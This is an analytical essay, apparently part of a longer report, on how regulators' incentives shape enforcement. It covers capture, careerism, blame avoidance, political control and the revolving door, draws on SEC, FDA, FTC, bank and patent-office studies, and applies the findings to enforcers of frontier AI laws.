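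The enforcement statistics of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, show how misleading such figures can be. In *Reporting Agency Performance*, Velikonja (2016) studied 15 years of the SEC's enforcement data. According to her abstract, as reproduced by JD Supra, the SEC counted many cases two or three times and overstated the fines it ordered. The Intercept (2015) adds that the totals included other agencies' fines and penalties that nobody collected. Better measures showed that the SEC's core enforcement had stayed about level since 2002, while the agency had moved towards strict-liability cases, in which it doesn't have to prove intent or carelessness. The SEC's enforcement director disagreed with a number of the study's observations, according to Insurance Journal's *Study Alleges SEC Inflates Enforcement Statistics* (2015).

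Velikonja argues that agencies report flattering figures partly out of vanity and partly to protect their funding. Several laws let Congress cut an agency's budget if it misses performance targets, which would threaten its ability to enforce the law at all.

Her findings only partly support the overreach view. The SEC looked tougher each year without penalising more innocent companies, by counting its cases generously and choosing easier ones. An AI enforcer could do the same by collecting small fines for late transparency reports and missing paragraphs in safety frameworks. Such cases need no engineers and are hard to lose. A long list of them would look impressive in an annual report even if no one had checked whether a model was dangerous.

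### Attorneys general who want higher office

Two recent attorneys general of California went on to higher office. Jerry Brown became governor in 2011, and Kamala Harris entered the US Senate in 2017. Eliot Spitzer became nationally known as New York's attorney general for his cases against Wall Street firms, and was elected governor in 2006. Andrew Cuomo, his successor as attorney general, was elected governor in 2010.

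These careers show that the job can lead to higher office, but not whether ambition changed which cases the four brought. A diligent attorney general with no such ambition might have brought the same ones. The closest good evidence is about district attorneys, the mostly elected prosecutors who handle local crime. *Prosecutor Politics* (Okafor 2021) compiles the political careers of every district attorney in office during the steepest rise in American imprisonment, roughly from 1986 to 2006. In years when a district attorney was up for election, courts sent more people per capita to prison and imposed more total months of prison. Okafor's methods are designed to separate the effect of the election from other changes. The economist Bryan McCannon also finds that prosecutors who worry about keeping their jobs shift resources from clearing cases to taking them to trial.

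Unlike most of a district attorney's defendants, frontier developers can pay for an opponent's campaign. An attorney general might therefore gain votes by suing one and lose them to the advertising that follows. Voters can easily understand a claim that a chatbot harmed a child, but few will follow a dispute over whether a company kept to its own safety framework. The maximum penalty under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, is $1 million per violation, which also makes for a modest headline. An ambitious California attorney general may well prefer to sue AI companies under older consumer-protection law, where penalties can multiply with the number of people affected, and leave SB 53 mostly unused.

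### The argument against creating new AI enforcers

Some critics of AI regulation conclude that legislatures shouldn't grant these powers at all. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson argues that no agency can pursue every violation, so officials must choose among them, and politics and careers will influence their choices as well as public harm. An ambitious regulator may pursue popular targets for the headlines and neglect harms that are more widespread but harder to see. He thinks the danger is greater with new technology because uncertainty about the facts gives officials more discretion.

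His main case study is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to stop hackers from breaking into sensitive government and financial systems. Ten years later Congress extended it to almost any computer connected to the internet. Prosecutors and private litigants then used its vague terms against conduct far from the original target, and courts have only recently restrained them.

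The case study is persuasive about vague laws but less so about laws for particular technologies, since the trouble came from how broadly Congress had written the act. Dickinson would rely on general legal principles instead of technology-specific laws, but an official looking for a famous defendant has more room to bring a case under a general ban on unfair conduct than under SB 53, which applies to a few companies and lists what they must do. Another of his examples is uncertain, because he cites both allegations that the US tax agency singled out conservative groups and later reporting that it had scrutinised groups on both sides.

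Dean Ball makes a different argument against a central regulator in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that developers need to share information about dangers and safety methods, but will hold back if "an aggressive regulator" could later use it against them. He also objects to giving government a monopoly on oversight. He proposes instead that government license several competing private bodies, of the kind now often called independent verification organisations. A developer that chose to join one and met its standards would gain protection from some lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models.

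Ball is right that if a company expects officials to turn every disclosure into a case, it will disclose as little as it can, and officials will then know less about the real dangers. But his paper is mostly about interest groups and says little about officials' own careers. Private inspectors would have career incentives too. Their organisations would need developers as customers, so a reputation for harshness would lose them business. Ball's plan includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, and it would need them, because it reduces the risk of overreach somewhat but increases the risk of leniency.

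### When a headline is good value

An agency that has the resources for only one serious investigation a year may be right to choose a prominent target. Other companies will read about the case, and some will change their behaviour without being investigated themselves. A big, well-publicised case can therefore be the most efficient way to protect the public, even if it also helps the official who brings it.

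Whether a large, visible case persuades other developers to comply depends on the evidence behind it. Suppose five developers each face a possible fine of €600 million, and each thinks a violation raises its chance of a penalty by five percentage points. Each will pay up to €30 million to comply. If the agency then proves a serious violation against one of them, the others may think the chance of a penalty has risen by ten points for violators only. Complying would now lower their chance of a penalty by 15 points, so each would pay up to €90 million. But if the agency fines a company that seems to have followed the rules, the others may conclude that the chance has risen by ten points for everyone. Even if the case gets just as much publicity, they will still pay only up to €30 million, because complying still lowers their chance of a penalty by only five points.

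Publicity also matters less here than in a field like restaurant inspection, because there are few frontier developers and each has lawyers who will study any decision, even one that gets little attention. Those lawyers would learn more from a clear ruling on what makes a risk assessment adequate than from a record fine with little explanation. An untested legal theory isn't much of a sign that an enforcer is acting for career reasons either, because the laws are so new that almost any case under them will involve one.

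### Telling deterrence from display

In principle, the test of this view is whether an office would have brought the same case on the same evidence if no outsider could learn who the defendant was. No one can run that experiment, but there is indirect evidence on parts of the question.

The timing of cases may help show whether career incentives are at work, because an office that cares about deterrence has little reason to file more cases just before an election or the end of its reporting year. In InvestmentNews' *SEC using 'flawed metrics' to report enforcement actions*, defence lawyers said the SEC is keener to settle as summer turns to autumn, near the end of its financial year on 30 September. That could be an ordinary deadline effect, so it would be more informative to check whether the cases filed in the rush are weaker than the others.

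Follow-through is harder to fake than an announcement. An agency that wants deterrence will collect the penalty and check that the company has made the changes it promised, while an official who mainly wanted the headline has little reason to do either. Court results also help, but only when considered alongside the difficulty of the cases. An office that never loses may be taking only easy cases, and lost cases, such as some merger challenges by American antitrust agencies, may have been worth trying.

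For frontier AI, it would be more useful to look at how an office closes investigations that find no violation than to compare how it treats famous and obscure companies that broke the same rule. That comparison could work in most industries, but nearly every frontier AI developer is famous. If officials announce that a well-known developer complied, they give up a possible headline and show other developers that compliance protects them.

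## The view that enforcers mainly avoid blame or obey whoever can dismiss them

Many officials mostly want to stay out of trouble, but the capture and overreach views both assume that officials are trying to get ahead. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver 2007) quotes a manager who had worked in Britain's National Health Service for nearly 20 years: "I have no intentions of falling over and making a mistake".

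Some officials practice blame avoidance, which means choosing the action least likely to bring criticism, whether or not it is the right one. They may go easy on a company or come down hard on it, depending on which mistake would attract more criticism. Other officials do what the politicians who control their budgets and jobs want. Neither motive reliably leads to weak or harsh enforcement.

### Keeping the company quiet

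In 1972 the economist George Hilton argued that the state commissioners who regulate American utilities would placate the companies in the hope of a job there, which he called "minimal squawk" behaviour. Commissioners' terms rarely coincide with governors' terms, so he reasoned that commissioners would not count on reappointment.

Leaver kept the phrase but dropped the industry job as a motive, because by then laws had largely stopped commissioners from taking one. The commissioners in her model want to make good decisions, but they also want their peers and future employers to think they are competent. This concern for their reputation can be enough to make them lenient.

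In the model, a utility's costs are either low or high, and only the company knows which. The commissioner should be tough and cut the company's prices if costs are low, but be generous and leave prices alone if costs are high. Commissioners see some evidence about the costs, and able commissioners read it correctly more often than weak ones. The company says it will publicise any tough decision that turns out to be wrong and keep quiet about generous ones. Outsiders therefore learn whether a decision was right only if it was tough.

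Suppose half of all commissioners are able and read the evidence correctly 90% of the time, while the rest manage 60%. If all of them follow the evidence, outsiders who see a correct tough decision will put the chance that the commissioner is able at 60%. After a wrong tough decision they will put it at 20%. A generous decision tells them nothing, so they stay at 50%. A weak commissioner who is tough can therefore expect an average of

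0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44%

which is worse than the 50% from being generous. An able commissioner who is tough can expect 56%, so only the weak ones have a reason to hide.

They also lose something by hiding, because they care about being right. Let W be the value a commissioner places on making the correct decision, and R the value of being thought able for certain. When the evidence suggests low costs, a weak commissioner who is tough has a 60% chance of being right, against 40% for one who is generous. The weak commissioner is therefore tempted to ignore the evidence when

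0.06 × R > 0.2 × W

or when reputation matters more than about 3.3 times as much as being right. Even then, weak commissioners won't be generous every time. If only able commissioners were ever tough, a tough decision would prove ability, and weak commissioners would want to make some too. Leaver shows that they end up following the evidence some of the time.

The company in this model offers no bribe and never lies. It only has to tell the truth selectively.

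### Ninety-nine electric utilities

Leaver tested the idea using the length of commissioners' fixed terms, which affects how much they care about their reputation. Commissioners with longer terms have more years to enjoy having made a good decision and look for their next job later, so they should care less about their reputation. Longer terms should therefore make commissioners tougher if they fear criticism, but more lenient if companies bribe them, because the two sides have more time to build trust.

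Leaver's data cover 99 electric utilities in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. When a utility's costs fall, its customers should pay less, but the utility has no reason to ask for a price cut, so the commission has to open a formal review. Leaver estimated how the yearly chance of a review varied with the length of commissioners' terms, allowing for past reviews and for differences between utilities, commissions and states.

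Moving from a five-year to a six-year term was associated with an increase of about six percentage points in the chance of a review. The increase was 12 points for utilities whose costs had fallen most and zero for those whose costs had risen most. Each extra year of term length was also associated with household electricity bills about $20 a year lower. Leaver (2009), the version published in the *American Economic Review*, also concludes that the data are inconsistent with capture and fit minimal squawk.

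Five states changed their terms during these years, including Pennsylvania, which cut its terms from ten years to five. The share of utilities facing a new review fell from 64% in 1982 to 5% in 1990 in those states, and from 57% to about 25% in states that kept terms of six years or more. The difference between the two groups is only weakly statistically significant.

The records don't consistently show whether the commission or the utility opened a review. If utilities had opened most of them to raise their prices, bills should have been higher where commissioners had longer terms, but they were lower. Experience may also explain the pattern, since commissioners with longer terms may have more of it. Leaver replies that reviews dropped immediately after states shortened commissioners' terms, before the commissioners could have lost any experience, but she did not follow individual commissioners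 over time.

The test is better at ruling out bribery than at ruling out Hilton's original idea, because a commissioner who hopes for an industry job would also be lenient on a short term and less lenient on a longer one. Leaver sets that possibility aside because the law had mostly barred such jobs, but it would be unwise to set it aside for frontier AI.

### Why the same fear makes drug regulators strict

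The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. If the FDA approves a drug that harms people, reporters can find the victims and the official who signed the approval. If it delays a good drug, some patients die whom the drug would have saved, but their families usually blame the disease.

According to *Drug Kingpin*, a critical review in Issues in Science and Technology of a book on the FDA, approving a harmful drug brings the regulator attacks from the media and patient groups and investigations by Congress, while delaying a drug seldom does. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* notes an exception for AIDS, where patients were organised and vocal enough that officials faced some consequences for withholding drugs. Even then, officials could answer that caution about experimental drugs was their job.

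Both are by critics of the FDA. They give a good reason to expect the agency to be too cautious, but the difference in blame doesn't show how many useful drugs it has held back, or whether patients would have wanted it to take more risks.

The book under review was by Daniel Carpenter, who with David Moss set the demanding standard for diagnosing capture described earlier. He has a higher opinion of the agency. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), he argues that the FDA's reputation for competence and vigilance is the main source of its power and has let it stand up to a very strong industry. The reputation also limits what the agency can do. In Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), he says the public values the agency because people believe it has kept them safe and generally "gets it right". One notorious approval could damage that belief far more than a hundred slow approvals.

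Officials become less cautious when delay is easier to see. Carpenter also studied the deadlines that Congress set for drug reviews, which make delays visible to the public. He explains in Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) that as a deadline approaches, investors, financial analysts and patient groups start to weigh in, and the FDA knows it will face criticism. Carpenter would rather have legislators pay for more reviewers and judge the agency by the quality of its reviews as well as their speed.

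### The error that nobody sees

In Leaver's model, the bias reverses if outsiders hear only about mistaken generosity, so weak officials become too tough. The bias disappears if outsiders hear about every mistake or about none. Officials who fear blame therefore lean towards whichever error is harder to see.

Suppose an official thinks there is a probability r that a model is dangerous. Let a be the blame to expect for wrongly letting it through, and b the blame for wrongly stopping it. An official who cares only about blame stops the model when r × a > (1 − r) × b, which means when

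r > b / (a + b)

*Certified Safe* (2024) argues that governments should seriously consider requiring approval for frontier models, much as the FDA does for drugs. An agency with this power could make two mistakes, approving a dangerous model or refusing a safe one. If both were equally embarrassing when exposed, but 90% of wrong approvals came to light and only 10% of wrong refusals did, officials who cared only about avoiding embarrassment would refuse any model they thought had more than a 10% chance of being dangerous.

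A threshold that low might be sensible if the danger is a catastrophe. But officials would set it by how visible their mistakes are, so they would apply it just as readily to a model whose worst failure was minor. The FDA comparison may also exaggerate how cautious they would be. A developer denied approval would complain loudly, and its customers might join in. If a rival or a foreign company released a similar model and nothing bad happened, the refusal would look foolish. Drug regulators face such comparisons too, but a new frontier model usually has competitors within months.

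Now suppose the agency can act only after a model has done harm. The harm will often be hard to trace. It may be unclear, for example, whether a fraud relied on a particular model. Few people will notice if the agency does nothing, but a developer that thinks a fine is unfair will say so at once. If 90% of wrongful fines come to light but only 10% of missed violations do, officials will want to be 90% sure of a violation before they act.

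A disaster that everybody blames on one model would reverse this. Leniency would become the visible mistake, and officials would have a reason to punish the developer even if it had taken every sensible precaution. Developers would therefore expect to go unpunished for most violations, but to be punished after a disaster whether or not they had complied. That gives them a reason to prevent disasters but little reason to follow the rules themselves.

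The laws in California and the EU fall between these cases. They don't require approval before release, but a developer can break them without hurting anyone. From day to day, their enforcers are in much the same position as Leaver's commissioners, because the developer will contest a penalty and nobody will hear about a violation that an official chooses to overlook. Published safety frameworks help a little, because journalists and rivals can compare them with what the developer did.

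Leaver suggests supporting groups whose interests oppose the company's, so that someone complains about leniency too, and having independent auditors publicise good decisions as well as bad ones. She also warns against filling short-term posts with mid-career professionals, such as academics, who care a lot about what their peers think. An AI regulator might find that advice hard to follow, since many of the people who understand frontier models fit that description.

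### The Federal Trade Commission and its senators

Officials may care less about the general public than about a few politicians. In the 1970s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection and antitrust law, sued the largest oil companies and cereal makers, investigated undertakers and used-car dealers, and tried to restrict television advertising aimed at children. By 1979 it had a reputation for being out of control. Congress held hostile hearings, halted the advertising rules and several investigations, and gave itself a veto over new FTC rules.

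Weingast and Moran (1983), in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?*, argued that the FTC had been obeying Congress all along, or at least the Senate subcommittee on consumer affairs that oversaw it. Until 1976, the subcommittee's leading members wanted an aggressive FTC, but only two of its six members in 1977 had sat on it the year before.

They measured senators' views with the ratings of Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal pressure group. These ratings alone correctly predicted 82% of senators' votes on FTC matters. Between 1977 and 1979 the subcommittee's average rating fell from 57 to 26, while the whole Senate's fell only from 46 to 38.

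*The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), Weingast and Moran's shorter account of the same research, describes how the FTC's cases varied with these ratings from 1964 to 1976. When the subcommittee was more liberal, the agency brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth in Lending Act, a new consumer law, and a smaller share under older laws on fur, wool and textile labels and an older law protecting small businesses.

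Senators rarely gave the FTC direct orders, but they could influence its budget and the choice of commissioners, and their staff informally monitored its work. Weingast and Moran argued that hearings are a punishment, so Congress seldom needs to hold them when an agency fears them. They were replying to scholars who had taken the scarcity of hearings as proof that Congress wasn't paying attention.

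That is a fair reply, but it means a lack of hearings can't distinguish an obedient agency from an independent one. The argument then depends mostly on the match between ratings and cases, and the main objection is that something else may have caused both to change. Consumer politics was changing nationally in those years. Ernest Gellhorn's *The Wages of Zealotry* (1980), republished by the Cato Institute, credits pressure from consumers and the Nixon administration with reviving the FTC. Congress also didn't pass the Truth in Lending Act until 1968, so an agency that simply enforced existing law would have brought more lending cases in the 1970s than in the mid-1960s, whoever sat on the subcommittee. Muris (1986), in *Regulatory Policymaking at the Federal Trade Commission*, disputed the extent of congressional control, and Weingast and Moran replied in the same issue.

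The estimates stop just before the events after 1976, which would have been a better test. The subcommittee turned against activism, but the FTC persisted until Congress punished it. Weingast and Moran attribute the delay to cases already under way and to a stubborn new chairman, Michael Pertschuk, who had been chief of staff of the Senate Commerce Committee in its activist years. They may be right, but the delay suggests that politicians can't always steer an agency quietly, even if they can eventually force it to change direction.

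### Presidents, budgets and formal independence

Foote (1988), in *Independent Agencies Under Attack*, discusses Weingast and Moran's study alongside the political scientist Terry Moe's study of the FTC and other independent agencies in the same period. Moe found that the agencies' behaviour shifted with the president's party. Foote concludes that formal structure is only one of many influences.

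One of her examples is the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which Congress made independent of the president. The Reagan administration failed to abolish it in 1981, but by 1988 the commission had lost more than 40% of its staff and almost a quarter of its budget. It acknowledged that cigarette lighters were a major cause of child deaths, then waited nearly three years to act. Conversely, the president could legally dismiss the head of the Environmental Protection Agency at any time, but after a scandal there in the early 1980s, dismissing the respected replacement, William Ruckelshaus, would have been politically damaging. Legal rules on dismissal therefore matter, but budgets and public standing can strengthen or weaken their effect.

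Foote also explains why drug companies did not campaign to shrink the FDA. They can't sell a new drug without its approval, so a smaller staff only means a longer wait. AI developers should likewise have a reason to defend the budget of an agency that approved their models, provided they couldn't get rid of the approval requirement itself. That reason doesn't apply to an office that only investigates and fines them.

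A strong reputation may not protect an agency from an administration determined to make cuts. In 2025 a former FDA staff member wrote in Asterisk that more of her former colleagues than she could count had left the agency within a few months, some through layoffs and others in frustration.

Elected politicians ought to have some say over enforcement, and an agency that follows them may still be doing its job well. But enforcement is less credible when a new government could change it. If a developer expects the next government to drop the case against it, it may violate the rules now and use every procedural delay available. If it expects a hostile government to punish it whether or not it complies, it will also see little reason to comply.

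Among the bodies that oversee frontier AI, political control is probably strongest at CAISI, which is part of the US Commerce Department. The attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois are elected, and no governor can simply dismiss them, but legislators still decide how many lawyers and engineers those offices can afford.

### What each account predicts

| What happens | If officials mainly avoid blame | If officials mainly follow politicians |
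|---|---|---|
| A disaster makes the news, but the same politicians stay in charge | Enforcement becomes much stricter at once | It becomes stricter only if those politicians want it to |
| An election brings in new overseers and nothing else changes | Little changes | Enforcement moves towards the new overseers' views, with a delay for open cases |
| A developer complains publicly about a fair penalty | Officials are more cautious next time | Officials back off if the politicians in charge agree with the complaint |
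| Auditors start publishing missed violations as well as wrongful penalties | Officials follow the evidence more closely | Little changes unless politicians respond |

A disaster followed by an election would tell us very little, because both motives could explain whatever officials did next.

These accounts also differ from capture and from careerist overreach. An official who fears blame will be gentlest with the developer that complains most effectively, even if that developer has never hired a regulator. After a disaster, a timid official and an ambitious one may both bring a weak case against a famous company, but in quieter times the ambitious one will still look for a big case while the timid one hopes to avoid one.

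## Does the prospect of an industry job soften enforcement? Evidence from financial regulators

Under the rent-seeking hypothesis, officials who hope for an industry job go easy on firms to win jobs or favours from them. Under the human-capital hypothesis, they enforce harder because employers pay for demonstrated skill.

Regulators seem to think about later jobs. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, found that federal employees cluster just below the salary at which limits on their later employment begin. According to Chicago Booth's *Should We Stop the Revolving Door?*, former staff of the SEC, the American financial-markets regulator, filed 789 notices in five years saying that they intended to represent outside companies before the agency. More than half came from people who had worked in enforcement.

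### Lawyers who sue over false accounts

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases over false company accounts between 1990 and 2007. By 2011, 31% of the lawyers had left for private law firms, 11% had gone elsewhere and the rest were still at the agency.

The researchers measured toughness by how much money the SEC obtained, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive. Charging a chief executive can antagonise someone influential, and it takes extra work because people who may be barred from their profession fight hard. They didn't count wins, because 93% of the cases settled and a settlement can mean anything from near-surrender by the agency to full payment by the company.

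Lawyers who later joined law firms obtained more money in the cases where the SEC obtained any, but did not differ from other lawyers on the other two measures. The pattern was clearer when the researchers considered which firms they joined. Firms that often defend clients against the SEC should value SEC experience most, so the researchers counted how often each departing lawyer's new employer appeared as a defence firm in their cases. Moving from the middle of that scale to the 75th percentile was associated with 28% more money, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive. The result for charges against chief executives is statistically the weakest.

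So the lawyers with the most to gain from pleasing defence firms were, on average, the toughest. They may have worked harder to impress those firms, or the firms may have picked the ablest lawyers. The results held when deHaan and colleagues controlled for education, experience and each lawyer's general likelihood of leaving. They also point out that if ability explained everything, good lawyers who left for other firms should have looked tough too. This is some evidence against the ability explanation, but specialist firms are probably also better at spotting good SEC lawyers. The distinction matters for policy because a ban on such jobs would make lawyers less tough only if the jobs had been motivating them, or if the best ones then stopped applying to the SEC.

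Some lawyers did look lenient. Those who left for specialist firms had fewer cases with criminal proceedings if they were based in Washington, near the SEC's senior officials. The SEC also obtained less money when the defence firms employed more of its former lawyers. This could reflect influence that people gain after leaving rather than favours they did beforehand. *Study Questions Risk of S.E.C. Revolving Door* (Wyatt, 2012) reports that an earlier version of the study had found no such advantage. Lawyers in their last year at the agency were also less likely to charge a chief executive, but that difference disappeared among the 15 who had cases both in that year and earlier.

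deHaan and colleagues looked at six situations in which the temptation might be strongest, mostly with three measures of toughness each. With that many comparisons, one or two could look lenient by chance. The Washington and former-colleague results are good reasons to look again, but weak evidence by themselves.

The study also leaves a large gap, because it could not test whether lawyers were tough on the firms that later hired them. None of the 336 lawyers joined a law firm they had litigated against in the sample, so the data can only show whether future defence lawyers were tough in general.

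### The cases that nobody sees

The SEC doesn't disclose which investigations it dropped without bringing charges, and it doesn't have to explain those decisions in court. An official who wanted to do a company a favour would therefore probably do it by dropping an investigation. Most of the lawyers whom deHaan and colleagues followed seem to have worked in the SEC's trial unit, which takes over after the agency has decided to bring charges, so few of them could have done this.

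This is the main weakness of research on enforcement, and it can reverse a result. Suppose two offices each find 100 real violations, of which 40 deserve a $10 million penalty and 60 a $2 million one. One office brings every case, while the other brings all the large ones, which would be hard to hide, but drops 45 of the small ones to please possible employers.

| | Office that brings every case | Office that does favours |
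|---|---|---|
| Large cases brought | 40 | 40 |
| Small cases brought | 60 | 15 |
| Average penalty per case | $5.2 million | $7.8 million |
| Chance that a violator pays | 100% | 55% |

A researcher who saw only the cases brought would conclude that the second office was 50% tougher. The opposite mistake is also possible, because an office that dropped 45 cases for poor evidence would have the same record.

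deHaan and colleagues tried to get at the problem indirectly. When a scandal is all over the news, the SEC has little choice but to bring a case, so a lenient lawyer would have to show leniency in the charges or the penalty. They found no sign of this in the cases with the most press coverage. But those are also the cases in which a favour would be most dangerous to the person doing it, so the test says little about quiet ones.

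Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Wyatt that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation. Spencer Barasch, a former SEC official, is a well-known example of the worry. While at the agency, he took part in decisions not to investigate Allen Stanford's financial firm, which turned out to be running a $7 billion Ponzi scheme, and after leaving he did work for the firm. In 2012 the SEC barred him from representing clients before it for a year because of that later work. The sanction doesn't show that hope of a job influenced the earlier decisions, but a study of filed cases would not include decisions not to investigate.

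Miller and Curry's study of federal prosecutors found that those who later became defence lawyers were more lenient. The study counted some decisions not to charge, which may help explain the finding.

### Bank examiners who take turns

Bank supervision offers a partial way around the problem, because examiners rate every bank, good or bad. State-chartered American banks answer to both state and federal supervisors, and a 1994 law lets the two take turns examining the same bank every 12 or 18 months. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation as a natural experiment. Because the schedule determines which supervisor comes next, federal examiners can't have seen the banks only at bad moments. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the study covered banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010.

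Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners, and state examiners raised ratings more often, partly undoing the federal downgrades. The gap was largest for the quality of a bank's management, the part of the rating that depends most on an examiner's judgement. Leniency also seems to have done harm. States whose examiners were more lenient than their federal counterparts had more bank failures, and the failed banks' assets sold at larger discounts.

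Agarwal and colleagues then asked why some states were more lenient than others. Local unemployment mattered most, which suggests that state supervisors worried about the effect of a crackdown on the local economy. A lack of money and skilled staff also mattered. The revolving door did not help explain the differences.

Of the studies of financial regulators described here, this one has the strongest research design, and it shows that enforcement can be badly lenient for reasons unrelated to industry jobs. It fits the view that officials respond to local politics, and it suggests that a lack of resources is important too. It is less conclusive about the revolving door, because a comparison of states can show that leniency doesn't rise and fall with the movement of staff into banks, but it could miss an individual examiner who is lenient toward one future employer.

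Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, studied when bank regulators leave their jobs. They collected about 34,000 online CVs of people who had worked for the Federal Reserve, other federal banking agencies or state banking departments at some point over roughly 25 years. They then compared moves into and out of regulation with the number of severe enforcement actions, such as orders to stop an unsafe practice, in each state and year.

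Lucca and colleagues found that more regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense, and even more people joined the agencies. If banks hired regulators as a reward for leniency, more should leave when enforcement is light. The pattern held when they compared states within the same year, so national booms and crises don't explain it. They suggest that people go into regulation to learn the rules and then sell that knowledge, which they call "regulatory schooling".

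They admit the test is somewhat naive. It compares numbers of people with numbers of actions and doesn't show what any one regulator did. A bank in trouble with its supervisors needs staff who can fix the problem, and it may hire regulators who had nothing to do with the tough decisions. The same pattern could appear even if some regulators were doing favours for individual banks.

The CVs also show that regulators are finding it harder to keep staff. Of those who entered banking regulation in 1988, 88% stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who entered twenty years later. Better-educated staff left sooner.

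### What the employer gets

Another way to tell favours from expertise is to see what happens to a company after it hires a former regulator. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) studied executives who joined financial firms between 2001 and 2015 after working for agencies such as the SEC and the Federal Reserve. On the day a firm announced such a hire, its shares rose by an average of 0.6% relative to its industry. Investors may have expected either favours or better management, so the rise alone doesn't distinguish the two hypotheses.

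In the quarter after a firm hired an executive from an agency that regulated it, the part of its share-price volatility specific to the firm fell by about 7.5% of its average. Firms also reduced their borrowing relative to their size, partly by paying smaller dividends. Neither change happened when a firm hired an executive without regulatory experience, or one from an agency that didn't regulate it. Shive and Forster think many firms hire former regulators because they need to reduce their risks, perhaps after an agency has told them to.

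They also found little evidence of fewer enforcement actions or lower fines in the two years before and after the hire. But they could see only public actions, so they conclude merely that if firms are trading jobs for favours, it is "not flagrant".

The evidence is more mixed outside enforcement. Emery and Faccio, in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, found that companies won more government contracts after appointing a recent official, and they attribute this mainly to the official's knowledge. But the parties were more likely to renegotiate the simpler contracts later, at the government's expense. A simple contract shouldn't need much expertise or renegotiation, so influence seems a likelier explanation there.

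### Patent examiners and the firms that hired them

The clearest evidence of favours comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them, and the examiners to their later employers, mostly law firms that file applications for inventors. An examiner with a few years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while one who also has a law degree can start at up to $160,000 outside the agency.

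Unlike the SEC's records, these data include applications that failed. Tabakovic and Wollmann could also compare how the same examiner treated different firms, and how different examiners treated the same firm. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. A firm that would normally have won 60 patents from an examiner would have won about 68 to 71 if it later hired that examiner.

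The examiners seem to have lowered their standards for future employers rather than received better applications from them. The office assigns applications within each technical speciality more or less at random, and the patents that examiners granted to their future employers later received 21% to 27% fewer citations, a rough measure of a patent's quality.

Tabakovic and Wollmann offer several pieces of evidence that examiners were seeking jobs, rather than firms simply liking those who happened to have been generous to them. Examiners who later left were also more generous to firms they might have hoped to join. Grants were 6.2% to 11% higher for other firms in the same postal area as the eventual employer. They were also higher for firms near the examiner's old university, and former examiners often end up working near their universities. Examiners chose their universities long before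 deciding any applications, so generosity can't have caused that link. Examiners who stayed at the office showed no such favouritism towards firms near their universities. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring, as one would expect if examiners were thinking about jobs.

Tabakovic and Wollmann don't claim that anyone made a deal, and an unspoken understanding would produce the same evidence. They also warn against concluding that the office should ban such moves, since the prospect of a better job may attract good examiners and make them work harder.

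### Why the patent office looks different

This finding contradicts the SEC study less than it seems to, because the two studies made different comparisons. deHaan and colleagues compared lawyers with each other, while Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how one examiner treated different firms. An official can be tougher than most colleagues and still make an exception for a future employer. Credit-rating analysts, who are private employees with a similar conflict of interest, seem to do both. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite two studies in which analysts gave somewhat better ratings to companies they later joined. In one, the analysts who did so were also more accurate overall.

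An agency's average toughness can therefore be a poor guide to deterrence. A developer that hires many regulators will care about its own chance of a penalty, which could be low even if the agency is tough on everyone else.

The decision's visibility probably matters too. An SEC civil complaint is public, and a weak one may embarrass the lawyer who signed it. Hardly anyone outside the patent office notices when an examiner is generous with one application, but the firm that filed it does, because the examiner's name is on the correspondence.

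Research on SEC accountants, who routinely review companies' financial statements, supports this. In *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, Toynbee describes a 2026 study, written with two colleagues, of reviewers who had worked for large accounting firms. These reviewers were less likely to detect an error if their old firm had audited the statements. The bias faded over the years, and since the reviewers had nothing to gain financially, it looks more like loyalty or shared habits of thought than a bid for a job. DeHaan and colleagues checked whether trial lawyers who had come from private law firms were softer and found no consistent difference.

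The two agencies also review their staff's work differently. At the patent office, a supervisor has to approve a junior examiner's decisions, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the approval as mostly a "rubber stamp". Supervisors have their own cases, they are rewarded for their unit's output, and examiners can hand in a pile of decisions just before a deadline. At the SEC, several people usually work on a matter and several levels of management check it. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) argues that this greatly reduces the risk of ordinary staff doing favours. The SEC's commissioners must also authorise a case before staff can file it.

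The likely employer also matters, because some employers gain more from leniency than others. Patent examiners and SEC lawyers both tend to join law firms, but those firms have different interests. A patent firm is already seeking patents from the examiner it might hire, and each grant helps it keep a client. A firm that defends companies against the SEC loses little when the agency is tough on another firm's client, and may gain business from it. A regulated company pays its own fines, so it has the most to gain from leniency.

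There is less research on direct employment by regulated companies, but some of it suggests leniency. *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, a literature review by Duchin and Wang (2024), cites a study in which American insurance commissioners who later moved to the private sector were more lenient than others. It also cites a study in which German companies faced fewer enforcement actions after appointing serving regulators to their boards.

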